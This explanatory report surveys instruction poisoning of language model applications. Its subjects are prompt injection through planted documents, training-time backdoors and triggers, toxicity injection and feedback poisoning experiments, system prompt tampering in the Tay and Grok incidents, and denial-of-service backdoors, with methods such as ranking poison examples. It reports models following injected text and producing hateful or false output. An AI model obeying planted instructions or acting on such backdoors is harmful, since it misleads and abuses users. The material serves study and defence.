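# Instruction Poisoning of Language Model Applications: Toxic Output, Denial of Service, and the Effects on Trust and Misinformation

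## What is instruction poisoning, and where does it enter an application?

Instruction poisoning means planting harmful text in the instructions, examples or documents that a language model application learns from or reads. The text can make a chatbot insult its users, stop answering, or repeat a false claim as fact. An attacker can plant it without breaking into the computer that runs the chatbot, sometimes just by writing it somewhere that the chatbot, or the company that trains it, will later read.

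A language model is a program that takes text and calculates how likely each possible next token is, where a token is a word or part of a word. It writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and calculating again. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and on its context, all the text the software gives it when it answers. Instruction poisoning can work through the weights or the context.

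### The parts of an assistant

An online shop that sells kitchen appliances might have a customer-service assistant on its website. The shop rents the model from an AI company and connects it to its own catalogue, policies and order system. This arrangement is common. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application. Much of the text that shapes the assistant therefore comes from people the shop has never dealt with.

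In pretraining, the first stage of training, the AI company has the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web, and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens, which is more than anyone can read. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy a listed domain and put new text there before the next developer downloads the pages.

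A model fresh from pretraining only continues text, so it might follow a customer's question with five more questions. The company therefore trains it further on pairs of instructions and good responses, which is called instruction tuning. Feedback training usually follows. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the company adjusts the first model towards responses that the second scores highly. Both stages use far less text than pretraining, and both may draw on many contributors by design. The shop may add its own round of training, for instance on old conversations between customers and staff, in which case customers have written about half of that data.

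The remaining text arrives while the assistant is in use. Suppose a customer asks whether she can return a kettle she has already used. The shop's software builds a context around the question. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions for every conversation, such as to be polite, discuss only the shop's goods, and never promise a refund. It then adds tool descriptions, which list the functions the model may call, such as an order lookup, and explain what each one does.

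Then the software searches for documents relevant to the question and copies them into the context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Often, it turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for stored passages with similar embeddings. For the kettle, the search might find the returns policy, a page of the manufacturer's manual and three customer reviews. The customer's question comes last in the context. If the model calls a tool, the software adds the result to the context and the model continues.

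### One stream of text

The shopkeeper sees orders from management, reference material, and a stranger's opinion of a kettle as different things, but the model receives them all as one long sequence of tokens.

Suppose one reviewer ends his praise of the kettle with a sentence telling AI assistants to inform customers that the shop has stopped accepting returns. Instruction tuning trains the model to follow requests, and the review now contains one. The model may summarise the sentence or carry it out as an instruction, and which it does depends only on learned probabilities. If the model carries it out, the sentence is a prompt injection, which is text in the model's input that the model follows although its author had no authority to instruct it.

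Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of language model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types a database command into a form field meant for a surname. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection because a database can accept the command and the surname separately. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) rejects the comparison for that reason in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025) and describes language models as "inherently confusable". ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's explanation that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers do mark off the system prompt and train models to give it more weight than a retrieved page, but this only makes a model less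 likely to obey instructions in the page.

Planted text can also affect an assistant's answers without containing a command. If the reviewer writes that the shop stopped accepting returns in March, the assistant may repeat the claim, because it is designed to report what the documents contain. A filter that looks for commands would miss this text.

### Who can write where

The places where text enters an application differ in who can reach them, how long the damage lasts and how many people it affects. They compare as follows for the shop's assistant.

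| Where text enters | Who can write there | How long the effect lasts | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Anyone whose web pages the AI company collects | Possibly as long as the model is in use; later training may weaken it | Potentially every application built on the model |
| Instruction-tuning examples | Contractors, volunteers, contributors to public datasets; the shop's customers, if it trains on old chats | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | Everyone who uses the tuned model |
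| Feedback data | Paid raters, and users whose ratings the company collects | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | Everyone who uses the tuned model |
| System prompt | The shop's staff, and anyone who gets into their accounts | Until someone corrects it | Every customer |
| Tool descriptions | The shop's developers and outside suppliers of tools | Until someone removes or corrects the description | Every customer whose context includes the tool |
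| Tool results | Whoever wrote the text that the tool fetches, such as a courier's delivery note | Usually one conversation | The customer in that conversation |
| Retrieved documents | Staff, manufacturers, reviewers, owners of outside websites | As long as the document stays in the store | Customers whose questions bring it up |
| User input | The customer, or the author of any text that she pastes in | One conversation, unless the assistant saves it | Mostly that customer |

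The entry points near the top of the table reach more people, but an attacker who uses them has to get text past data cleaning and later training, and cannot easily tell whether it survived. Reviews reach fewer people but take a minute to write. A change to the system prompt by an insider or an intruder matters so much because it reaches many people and takes effect immediately. In July 2025, the company xAI attributed abusive posts by its chatbot Grok to altered instructions of this kind.

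User input is an unusual entry point because the person who supplies the malicious instruction also receives the output. A customer who talks the assistant into swearing, for example, is mostly responsible for the result. Vassilev and colleagues call this a direct attack and distinguish it from indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants the text and the ordinary user is often the one harmed. Most of the harm that matters for trust and misinformation comes from indirect injection, because the person reading the answer doesn't know that anyone has tampered with it.

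### Training-time and run-time poisoning

Training-time poisoning changes the model's weights through pretraining, fine-tuning or feedback data. Fine-tuning is any further training of a pretrained model, including instruction tuning. Run-time poisoning acts through text in the context when the model answers, without changing the weights. Security writers also call run-time attacks "inference-time attacks" or, in OWASP's *Input threats*, "threats through use".

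Run-time poisoning can outlast a session. The security company Vectra AI's guide *Data poisoning* contrasts lasting training-time poisoning with prompt injection, whose effect typically ends with the session. But the kettle review stays in the shop's document store and can mislead another customer a month later. A more reliable difference is that training-time poisoning is harder to repair. The shop can delete a review in an afternoon, but it has no way to remove a learned behavior from the weights of a model that another company trained, and it may not be able to find the examples that caused it.

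Some training-time attacks produce a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker adds the trigger to some of the training examples and replaces their correct responses with his own. A model trained on the resulting data behaves normally on ordinary input but gives the attacker's response when the trigger appears. In the shop's case, an attacker might take a public instruction dataset and add examples that answer every question about a certain brand of blender with contempt. The shop's staff could test the assistant extensively on other products and see nothing wrong.

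The blender's name is a simple trigger. Researchers have also used sentence structure, writing style, a topic of conversation and a switch of language. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude that a trigger is better understood as a class of conditions than as a single string. That makes triggers much harder to find, because a defender cannot just try every word in the dictionary.

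Poisoning can also work without a trigger. Li and colleagues use the term safety alignment drift for a general shift in what a model will and will not do after further training. The model may comply too readily with harmful requests, or it may refuse harmless ones, which is called over-refusal. An assistant that has drifted misbehaves with every user, so the shop will probably notice the problem sooner than it would notice a backdoor, though it may assume the model is just bad.

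An attacker can also supply the model itself instead of poisoned data. Fendley and colleagues call this model poisoning. The attacker controls the training procedure and hands over a finished model that already has the unwanted behaviour. Li and colleagues add the case of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people share on public sites. A shop might download one to improve its assistant's Italian, for example.

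### Wrong answers and no answers

Security engineers sort attacks by the property of the system that they damage, and the two that matter here are integrity and availability. An attack on integrity makes the system produce output that serves the attacker's purpose. For example, the assistant might tell the customer that returns have ended, or call her an idiot for asking. An attack on availability keeps people from getting timely and consistent use of the system, which is usually called denial of service. The assistant might reply with gibberish, refuse to discuss kettles, or work through an endless task while the customer waits.

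A single attack can involve both integrity and availability. A backdoor that produces gibberish uses a method familiar from integrity attacks, but it also makes the application less available by denying the customer a usable answer. Vassilev and colleagues list data poisoning and indirect prompt injection under both categories. They treat violating privacy and getting forbidden help from a model as separate goals. Stealing a customer's address through her chat would be a privacy attack.

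### Narrow and broad senses of "poisoning"

Specialists disagree about what counts as poisoning. Fendley and colleagues limit the term to attacks on training and fine-tuning, but note that it is underspecified even there, since some researchers mean only tampering with data and others include tampering with the training procedure. Vassilev and colleagues also tie poisoning to the training stage in their glossary, but elsewhere in the same work they use "knowledge base poisoning" for planting documents in a RAG system, which involves no training. Vectra AI's definition is the broadest of the three and covers four targets: pretraining data, fine-tuning and preference data, retrieval indexes, and the tool definitions, tool outputs and memory of AI agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks with tools.

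The best-known attempt to separate poisoning from related risks comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks. The fourth entry in its 2025 list for language model applications, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, covers the manipulation of pretraining, fine-tuning and embedding data. Prompt injection has a separate entry at the top of the list, and weaknesses of embeddings and vector search have another in eighth place. Under this scheme, a false example in the shop's fine-tuning set is poisoning, and a command in a customer's message is prompt injection. The kettle review fits both categories, because it becomes embedding data once the shop's software indexes it and injects a prompt once the model reads it. The categories also overlap in OWASP's own examples, since two of the five attack scenarios in the poisoning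 entry mention prompt injection as a method. The entry also classes poisoning as an integrity attack, which fits false and toxic replies better than an assistant that has stopped working.

OWASP (2026) has since published a new edition of its list. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, data and model poisoning now ranks fifth, unbounded consumption (the unchecked use of computing resources) sixth, and misinformation seventh. Prompt injection is still first, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have missed the top ten if OWASP had ranked by recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes the low count to security teams' efforts to stop prompt injection, which mean that fewer successful attacks reach the public databases. That may be true, but the count would also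 be low if attackers seldom tried it, and the ranking largely reflects what practitioners fear.

From here on, this report uses "instruction poisoning" in the broad sense, to cover text planted in either the training data or the context. A customer who receives a false answer about returns cannot tell whether it came from a web page that the AI company collected two years ago or from a review posted last night, and she will react the same way in both cases. The terms "training-time" and "run-time" distinguish the two where the difference matters, as it does for persistence and repair.

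### Three measures

Experiments on poisoning report their results mainly in three numbers. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the attacker's intended behaviour appears:

attack success rate = inputs that produce the intended behaviour ÷ inputs tested

If the shop's engineers ask 200 questions about the blender and 150 replies are contemptuous, the rate is 75%. For a backdoor, the test inputs are the ones that contain the trigger, so the 75% applies only to those inputs, not to all customers' questions. The engineers also need to compare the rate with that of a clean model, which might be rude once or twice in 200 replies.

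Whoever measures an attack has to decide what counts as success. Fendley and colleagues use a scoring function that gives each output a value between 0 and 1, and the attack success rate is the average. With a graded toxicity score, an average of 0.3 could mean thirty vicious replies in a hundred or a hundred slightly rude ones, which are very different outcomes for a help desk.

The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has planted or altered. If the shop fine-tunes its model on 20,000 conversations and 100 of them are poisoned, the rate is 0.5%. The rate depends on the unit counted. If the poisoned conversations are 50 words each and the others are 500, the attacker has supplied only about 0.05% of the words. In pretraining, the absolute number of poisoned documents may be a better guide than the percentage. One team found that 250 were enough to plant a gibberish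 backdoor in every model it tested.

Fendley and colleagues write that adding poisoned examples usually makes an attack more successful, up to a point after which further examples add little, and the model's ordinary performance suffers. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore looks for the fewest poisoned examples that will work.

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens to which the model gives the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, each calculated from the tokens before it, the formula is

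perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8 to the words of the reply "Your kettle ships tomorrow", with each word counted as one token. The product of these probabilities is 1/256, its fourth root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal of that, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had chosen among four equally likely words at each step. Four random words with a probability of 1/1,000 each would give a perplexity of 1,000.

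A jump in the perplexity of a model's replies is a sign that it has begun to produce gibberish, provided that the same model supplies the probabilities before and after. Some filters also measure the perplexity of incoming text to catch strings of characters that no person would write. Perplexity doesn't help detect a well-written lie such as "The shop no longer accepts returns," because the wording is predictable.

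### From a bad reply to its consequences

All three numbers describe data or model output. What people do afterwards is another matter, and there are two chains of consequence to test.

If a poisoned assistant insults a customer or answers in nonsense, she can see that it has failed. She decides that it is unreliable and stops using it, and she may also think less of the shop or of chatbots in general. Other failures are hidden from her. For example, the assistant might falsely tell her, in good English and a helpful tone, that the maker has recalled the kettle because its lining contains lead. She believes it, warns her sister and posts the news to a neighbourhood group. Vassilev and colleagues refer to this danger when they write that attackers can "weaponize the trust" that users place in such systems.

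Either chain can stop at any step. The customer may laugh at the insult and ask again, or look up the recall and find nothing, or believe it and tell nobody. The two chains also depend on opposite conditions, since people lose trust when they notice that something is wrong, and a falsehood spreads best when they do not. Both effects can still occur in the same case. The neighbours may read the post before her sister checks the story a week later and finds that there was never any lead, which gives the customer a reason to distrust the assistant.

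## How are chatbots made to give toxic replies?

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within 24 hours. The company's research arm and Bing team had built it to chat with the public, as Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016). Tay imitated a young American woman, and Microsoft promised on its website that the bot would get smarter the more people talked to it.

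A Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users" to draw inappropriate replies from its chatbot Tay, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Within hours Tay was repeating offensive remarks, and then it began to write its own racially and politically charged posts. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* (2016) reports racist, sexist and xenophobic slurs, and the technology site Motherboard also reports Holocaust denial and praise for Hitler. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised on 25 March. He pointed out that XiaoIce, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China, had never faced this kind of abuse, so the company's experience there had been a poor guide to Twitter. Five days later Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during a test, and it posted about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

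A bot can repeat a user's slur just because the slur is in its context. If it produces new slurs for other people, earlier conversations may have changed the bot, which would be training-time poisoning. Researchers have since tested this kind of poisoning directly.

### Abuse in the training conversations

Developers usually fine-tune a conversational model on pairs of a context, meaning the last few turns of a conversation, and the response that came next. In toxicity injection, an attacker adds pairs with abusive responses, and the model learns these the way it learns the rest. (AutoPoison, another attack on training pairs, can produce needless refusals instead of abuse.)

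The kitchen shop's assistant could pick up such pairs in several ways. *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) lists poisoned datasets on public sites, abusive posts in forums that developers scrape, and dishonest data suppliers. If the shop retrains its assistant on recent chats, attackers can also pose as customers to plant the pairs. Even without an attacker, a developer who trains on Reddit threads will collect plenty of abuse.

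Cheruvu and colleagues poisoned three models. BART is a general text model with 140 million weights. BlenderBot, a chatbot from Meta, has 400 million, and LLaMA-2-Chat, which Meta had already trained to avoid unsafe replies, has 7 billion. The harmless training conversations came from PersonaChat, a dataset in which paid workers chat in assigned roles.

In the first test, 30% of 40,000 training pairs were offensive, with insults, threats or hate speech. In the second, 10% of 22,000 pairs were toxic in ways that are hard to see without the context. The response might agree with a hateful remark, express a stereotype, or ignore signs that the user was thinking of self-harm. The researchers used a lower rate in the second test only because they had fewer examples.

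They then gave each chatbot 1,000 toxic contexts and 1,000 harmless ones. The Response Toxicity Rate is the percentage of replies that a separate classifier judged toxic, averaged over three training runs. These are the rates for toxic contexts:

| Chatbot | Offensive test, clean data | Offensive test, 30% poisoned | Context-dependent test, clean data | Context-dependent test, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
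| BlenderBot | 4.6% | 14.2% | 13.1% | 69.9% |
| BART | 2.5% | 22.8% | 10.0% | 79.8% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 8.8% | 50.8% | 13.1% | 59.6% |

For harmless contexts, the rate of toxic replies was about zero. A customer asking politely about a kettle would probably notice nothing wrong, nor would an engineer who tested the chatbots only with polite questions. The chatbots are mostly abusive to people who are abusive first. The exception is a user who mentions self-harm, because the second test counts her message as a toxic context.

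Safety training did not protect LLaMA-2-Chat, which had the highest rate of the three in the offensive test. The true rates are probably higher than those in the table, because Cheruvu and colleagues tuned their classifiers to avoid false alarms, which meant the classifiers caught only about 60% of the toxic examples in a check against labelled data. However, 30% is a very large share of a dataset for an attacker to control, though the researchers cite earlier work by Weeks and colleagues in which 1% was enough.

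They also reproduced an attack from that earlier work on a chatbot that learns from its users, as Microsoft said Tay would. They used language models to pose as ordinary users and hold toxic conversations with a version of BART, then retrained it on those conversations. When the attackers were abusive on every subject, the retrained chatbot gave toxic replies to 54.8% of toxic contexts and 13.8% of harmless ones. The 13.8% shows that the near-zero figure from the first experiments does not hold for every attack. When the attackers tied the abuse to a trigger phrase, the chatbot's toxic reply rate was 62.2% with the trigger and 1.2% on harmless contexts.

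### Repairing the data

One remedy is to find the toxic pairs and delete them before training. Cheruvu and colleagues built a detector by showing each pair to a LLaMA-2-Chat model and asking whether it would be safe to continue the conversation. If the model gave "no" a probability of at least one half, they counted the pair as toxic. The detector's average F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 90.3%, compared with 74.5% for OpenAI's moderation service and 70% for Google's Perspective API.

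Deleting the pairs the detector flagged cut LLaMA-2-Chat's rate of toxic replies in the offensive test from 50.8% to 28.2%, still more than three times the rate with clean data. The toxic pairs the detector missed were enough to teach the model to give toxic replies.

Optimus, the defence the paper is named after, therefore replaces toxic responses instead of deleting the pairs. The replacement is either a stock apology or a considerate reply that a safety-trained model writes to fit the context. Replacement probably works better than deletion because it gives the chatbot good examples of how to answer an abusive message, which help counter any bad ones that remain. With the researchers' own detector, this step cut the rate of toxic replies from BlenderBot and BART to 0.1% or less in both tests. It worked less well for LLaMA-2-Chat, which still gave toxic replies 27.5% of the time in one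 setting that relied on OpenAI's service.

A further round of training deals with most of the remainder. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies without a separate model to score them. For a context x, a replacement reply h and a toxic reply t, training maximises the average of

log σ( β [ log( π(h|x) / π₀(h|x) ) − log( π(t|x) / π₀(t|x) ) ] )

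Here π is the probability that the chatbot gives to a reply, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this round. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the chatbot may move from the copy. The expression grows when the replacement becomes more likely than it was in the copy and the toxic reply less likely. The chatbot thus learns to shift from toxic replies toward their replacements, and this shift can carry over to kinds of abuse that the detector missed.

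With all of Optimus's steps in place and replies written to fit the context, LLaMA-2-Chat's rate of toxic replies fell to 1.2% in the offensive test and 3.2% in the context-dependent one, both below the rates for a chatbot trained on clean data. The chatbot became slightly worse at predicting ordinary conversation. Its perplexity in the offensive test was 6.22, compared with 5.31 for the poisoned chatbot and 4.27 for the one trained on clean data. Fine-tuning took about twice as long. In the attack by fake users, Optimus reduced every rate below 1%.

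Attackers who knew about the defence did not gain much. Cheruvu and colleagues added optimised text to the toxic pairs, which lowered the share that the detector caught by 52 percentage points, but the chatbot's final toxicity rate was only 7.9%. Attacking the model that writes the replacement replies worked better. About a tenth of its replies, which were meant to be considerate, were toxic, and the chatbot's rate rose to 17.3%, somewhat above the 13.1% for clean data.

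Optimus can compensate for a detector that misses much of one type of toxicity, provided that type does not account for most of the poison. Cheruvu and colleagues overstate this when they write that Optimus can tolerate a detector that misses 85% of one type. That was true for stereotypes and for ignored distress, but when the detector missed 85% of the replies that agreed with hateful remarks, the most common type, the chatbot's toxicity rate was 46%.

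### Poisoning through user feedback

An attacker may be able to make a chatbot abusive without writing a single abusive training response. In feedback training, the developer often has the model answer prompts from users, and the second model, known as the reward model, scores the answers. The quantity that training maximises is

R = r(x, y) − λ · D(M‖M₀)

where r(x, y) is the score for reply y to prompt x, D measures how far the model M has moved from its starting point M₀, and λ sets the penalty for moving. Users supply only x. But the reward model makes mistakes, and a user can look for prompts that bring them out.

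Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, made a model give toxic replies to prompts containing a particular keyword, the name of a political figure. They searched for prompts that contained the name and led a model to write toxic replies that the reward model still scored highly. Training on these prompts rewards the model for being toxic when the name comes up. One method selected such prompts from existing text. The other put a toxic sentence in the prompt and used an optimisation program to find a prefix that made the model repeat the sentence. They had no access to the target model or its reward model, so they developed the prompts on substitute models.

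About 40 of the 4,000 training prompts, or 1%, were poisoned. Chen and colleagues estimate that two to ten users could supply 1% of a dataset like the one behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They tested the trained models on 700 toxic comments from Wikipedia and scored the replies for toxicity. After poisoning by the second method, a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion weights scored an average of 0.078 without the name and 0.254 with it. The first method raised the score by only 26.5% at the same poisoning rate. In the unpoisoned model, adding the name slightly lowered the score, from 0.079 to 0.074.

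So the attack worked, and the name alone did not explain the toxic replies. It is less clear how well the attack would work on a commercial chatbot. The average of 0.254 in reply to abusive comments is far lower than it would be if the chatbot insulted everyone who mentioned the politician. The reward models in these tests were also simple classifiers of hate speech, toxic comments or sentiment. The attack would be harder against a company that also scores answers for helpfulness and accuracy.

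*PoisonBench* (2024) tests how 21 widely used models are affected when attackers tamper with preference data. Larger models were not inherently more resistant, and the effects sometimes carried over to triggers that were absent from the poisoned data. This kind of attack requires access that ordinary users lack.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by an ordinary user, who can type prompts and click thumbs up or down. The user asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvotes the false one whenever it appears. The random choice matters because feedback can only reinforce what the model writes, and has little effect on what it would always write anyway. When the researchers tried the request on GPT-5, then a leading model, it gave the false statement 43% of the time.

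Researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 pieces of feedback, 200 of them poisoned. The model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions before the attack and in up to 65% afterwards. But when the researchers asked it what the animal was, it gave its old answer. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, the false claim appeared in only 16% of open-ended replies. By contrast, after the standard attack with 200 poisoned examples, the model wrote code with an unsafe setting in 60% of its open-ended programming answers.

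Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favor something it already knows how to do than to replace what it knows. They did not test abuse, but by their reasoning, training a model to insult users should be more like training it to write insecure code than training it to believe in the invented animal, since a model trained on the web has seen many insults. However, the attacker can only upvote an insult if the model sometimes writes one, and a model with good safety training may refuse to flip a coin between an insult and a harmless reply.

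### Toxic replies without any poison

Clean models can be abusive too. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) measured how often two public chatbots gave toxic replies. They fed the chatbots a million posts from a politics board on 4chan, a forum known for its toxicity, and another large sample from Reddit. They scored each post and reply with Google's Perspective API and counted a score of at least 0.5 as toxic.

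About 8% of a small BlenderBot model's replies to the 4chan posts were toxic. Most of these followed harmless posts, with 5.2% of all exchanges pairing a harmless post with a toxic reply and 3.2% pairing a toxic post with a toxic reply. On Reddit, about 0.5% to 1.5% of harmless posts drew toxic replies, depending on the chatbot and the forum. Questions were more likely than statements to draw toxic replies, as were posts about race, gender or politics. The study counted posts as harmless if they received a low toxicity score, and some of them were not ordinary small talk.

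Si and colleagues then built ToxicBuddy, a system that writes more questions of this kind. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on the harmless posts that had drawn toxic replies. They tested the questions on three chatbots not used in the first measurements. Between 3.3% and 8.3% of the questions drew a toxic reply, and refinements raised the range to 4–10.7%. A safety filter cut the original rates to 0.5–3.8%, but made the chatbots considerably less useful.

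ToxicBuddy finds existing faults in chatbots without changing their weights or standing instructions. They most likely had these faults because their developers trained them on social media. The chatbots were small models that predate today's safety training, so the percentages are weak evidence about current assistants. But if the shop's assistant insults a customer once, the shop still cannot tell from that reply whether somebody poisoned the assistant, the customer happened to ask a question that triggered the insult, or the model was always prone to insults.

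### Changing the standing instructions

An attacker who can edit the system prompt has no need for clever questions. Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, give this attack a formal definition. Let f(s, x) be the model's answer to a user's message x under the system prompt s. A replacement prompt s′ is poisoned if there is some non-empty set of messages X such that

f(s′, x) ≠ f(s, x) for every x in X

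The set X can be as small as one message, and the attack matters more as X grows. Taken literally, the definition is too broad, because it covers any edit that changes an answer, including one that corrects a mistake. Models also choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt and question can produce different answers. An edit is poisoning only if the attacker intends to make the answers worse or harmful, a purpose that Guo and Cai describe separately.

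An attacker might poison a chatbot's prompt by breaking into the application, exploiting a flaw in an outside software library that the application uses, or intercepting the traffic between the application and the model. The attacker might also publish an application with the poisoned prompt already in it and wait for people to install it.

The crudest edit is a direct order, such as telling the model to lower every score it gives. A subtler one plants false examples, which the model imitates. If the chatbot remembers earlier messages, the attacker can strengthen the effect by sending a few well-chosen ones before the real users arrive. The subtlest kind uses examples with correct answers but faulty reasoning. Guo and Cai's examples compare 9.7 with 9.8, and 10.11 with 10.22, by treating the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers. Both conclusions are right, so someone who checked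 only the answers in the prompt would find no errors. But a model that follows the same method will decide that 7.18 is greater than 7.8, because 18 is greater than 8.

Guo and Cai report that such edits worked on mathematics, programming, logic and language tasks without tricks to get past the models' safety training. The edits still worked when users asked the model to reason step by step. However, in the May 2025 version of the paper, they rate the effects in words rather than percentages, and they test for wrong answers, not toxic ones. The best evidence that a system prompt can make a chatbot abusive comes from a company that made its own chatbot abusive this way.

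### Grok, May 2025

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and it replies publicly when users tag it in discussions on the social network X. For several hours on 14 May 2025, many of its replies brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever the question. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then discussed attacks on white farmers. Grok did the same when other users asked about the name of a streaming service or cuts to Medicaid.

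The next day, xAI said that somebody had made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. According to the statement, which VentureBeat prints at length, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the company's review process. This suggests that an insider made the change rather than an outside attacker, but xAI named nobody. Grok's replies to users attributed the change to a "rogue employee", but they are not independent evidence, since a chatbot can produce a plausible explanation without any information about what happened.

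A similar case had occurred in February, when a change to the system prompt briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and reversed the change.

Most of the May replies were not abusive in tone. VentureBeat calls them coherent and sometimes nuanced, and some included the caveat that the claim was disputed. They stood out because they were irrelevant. A prompt that made the chatbot raise the subject only when someone asked about South Africa might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

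xAI announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. All three address the danger of an employee acting alone. They offer less protection against a change that the company makes itself.

### Grok, July 2025

On 8 July, Grok began posting antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Some of these posts were unprovoked. xAI paused Grok's replies that evening and later apologised for its "horrific behavior". According to the company's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to the software around the model at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had mistakenly restored a set of old instructions, which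 remained in effect for 16 hours.

xAI says that it experimented with the instructions to find out which lines had caused the trouble. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Others told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce any hate speech that was already in the discussion.

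This explanation fits the way language models work. When Grok answers a post, its context includes the earlier posts in the thread. If it is instructed to match their tone, those posts become examples to follow, even when extremists wrote them. On xAI's account, the original fault was an operator's error, and outsiders supplied the hateful text. Some of them may have done so on purpose. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and open to manipulation. But the extremists' posts could have this effect even if they didn't know about the faulty update or weren't thinking about Grok.

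The old instructions may not have been the only cause. Around the same time, xAI had deliberately changed Grok's system prompt. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a non-profit that informs the public about AI, told Fortune (2025) that the new version instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased. The new prompt also instructed Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them.

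The New York Times tested Grok's answers to political questions while xAI was making these changes. The Decoder reported that by 11 July, the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, though Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. Editing a prompt can therefore shift the political slant of a chatbot's answers within days, but not equally on every subject. The test did not measure hatred, so it cannot show how much the deliberate edits contributed to the posts of 8 July.

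After the incident, xAI removed the old code, reorganised the system around it and published the new system prompt. It had promised in May to publish its prompts, but the programmer Simon Willison found that the published history did not include the line about offending politically correct people, which xAI blamed for the July posts. Willison recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically when it goes into use, instead of by hand.

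The July posts then affected the next version of the chatbot. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the viral "MechaHitler" joke. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said on the subject. Willison (2025) reports that xAI responded by adding another line to the system prompt, instructing Grok to base its answers on its own analysis and not on what earlier versions had said.

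## How does poisoned training data make a model unusable?

Poisoned training data can also stop a model from giving usable answers. The model may reply with fragments of text, refuse harmless requests, or keep writing until the software cuts it off. Researchers demonstrated all three failures in 2023 and 2024 on models that developers have since replaced. Later work has produced similar failures in newer models.

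### Fragments instead of answers

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues trained models to fail whenever a particular name appeared in the input. They used Tk-Instruct, a family of models trained on a public collection of hundreds of tasks, such as translating, summarising and writing titles. The collection's organisers encourage anyone to submit examples. The attacker could only submit examples and had no access to the model's weights.

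Some poisoned examples change a model more than others. To find the best ones, the researchers started from a much simpler program, which labels a text as positive or negative by adding up a weight for each word or phrase. Let x be the number of times the trigger occurs in a text and s the text's total score, where a high score means positive. Training on that text with the label "positive" raises the trigger's weight in proportion to

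x ÷ (1 + eˢ)

A text that contains the trigger once and already scores +2 gives 0.12. A text that contains it three times and scores −2 gives 2.64, about 22 times as much. The best poison therefore repeats the trigger and has a label that the program would not have predicted. Wan and colleagues assumed that the same would hold roughly for a language model, and ranked candidate texts by

φ = (count of the trigger) − (probability that a model calls the text positive)

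with both quantities scaled to run from 0 to 1. A model of their own supplied the probabilities.

The researchers first used this method to make models classify any text containing the trigger as positive. The training data was ten datasets of about 500 examples each, so 100 poisoned examples made up about 2% of the total. A model with 3 billion weights misclassified 92.8% of negative texts containing the trigger, on tasks that were not in its training data. Those 100 examples had false labels, which a careful checker might notice. With 100 correctly labelled poisoned examples, the error rate was still 55.6%.

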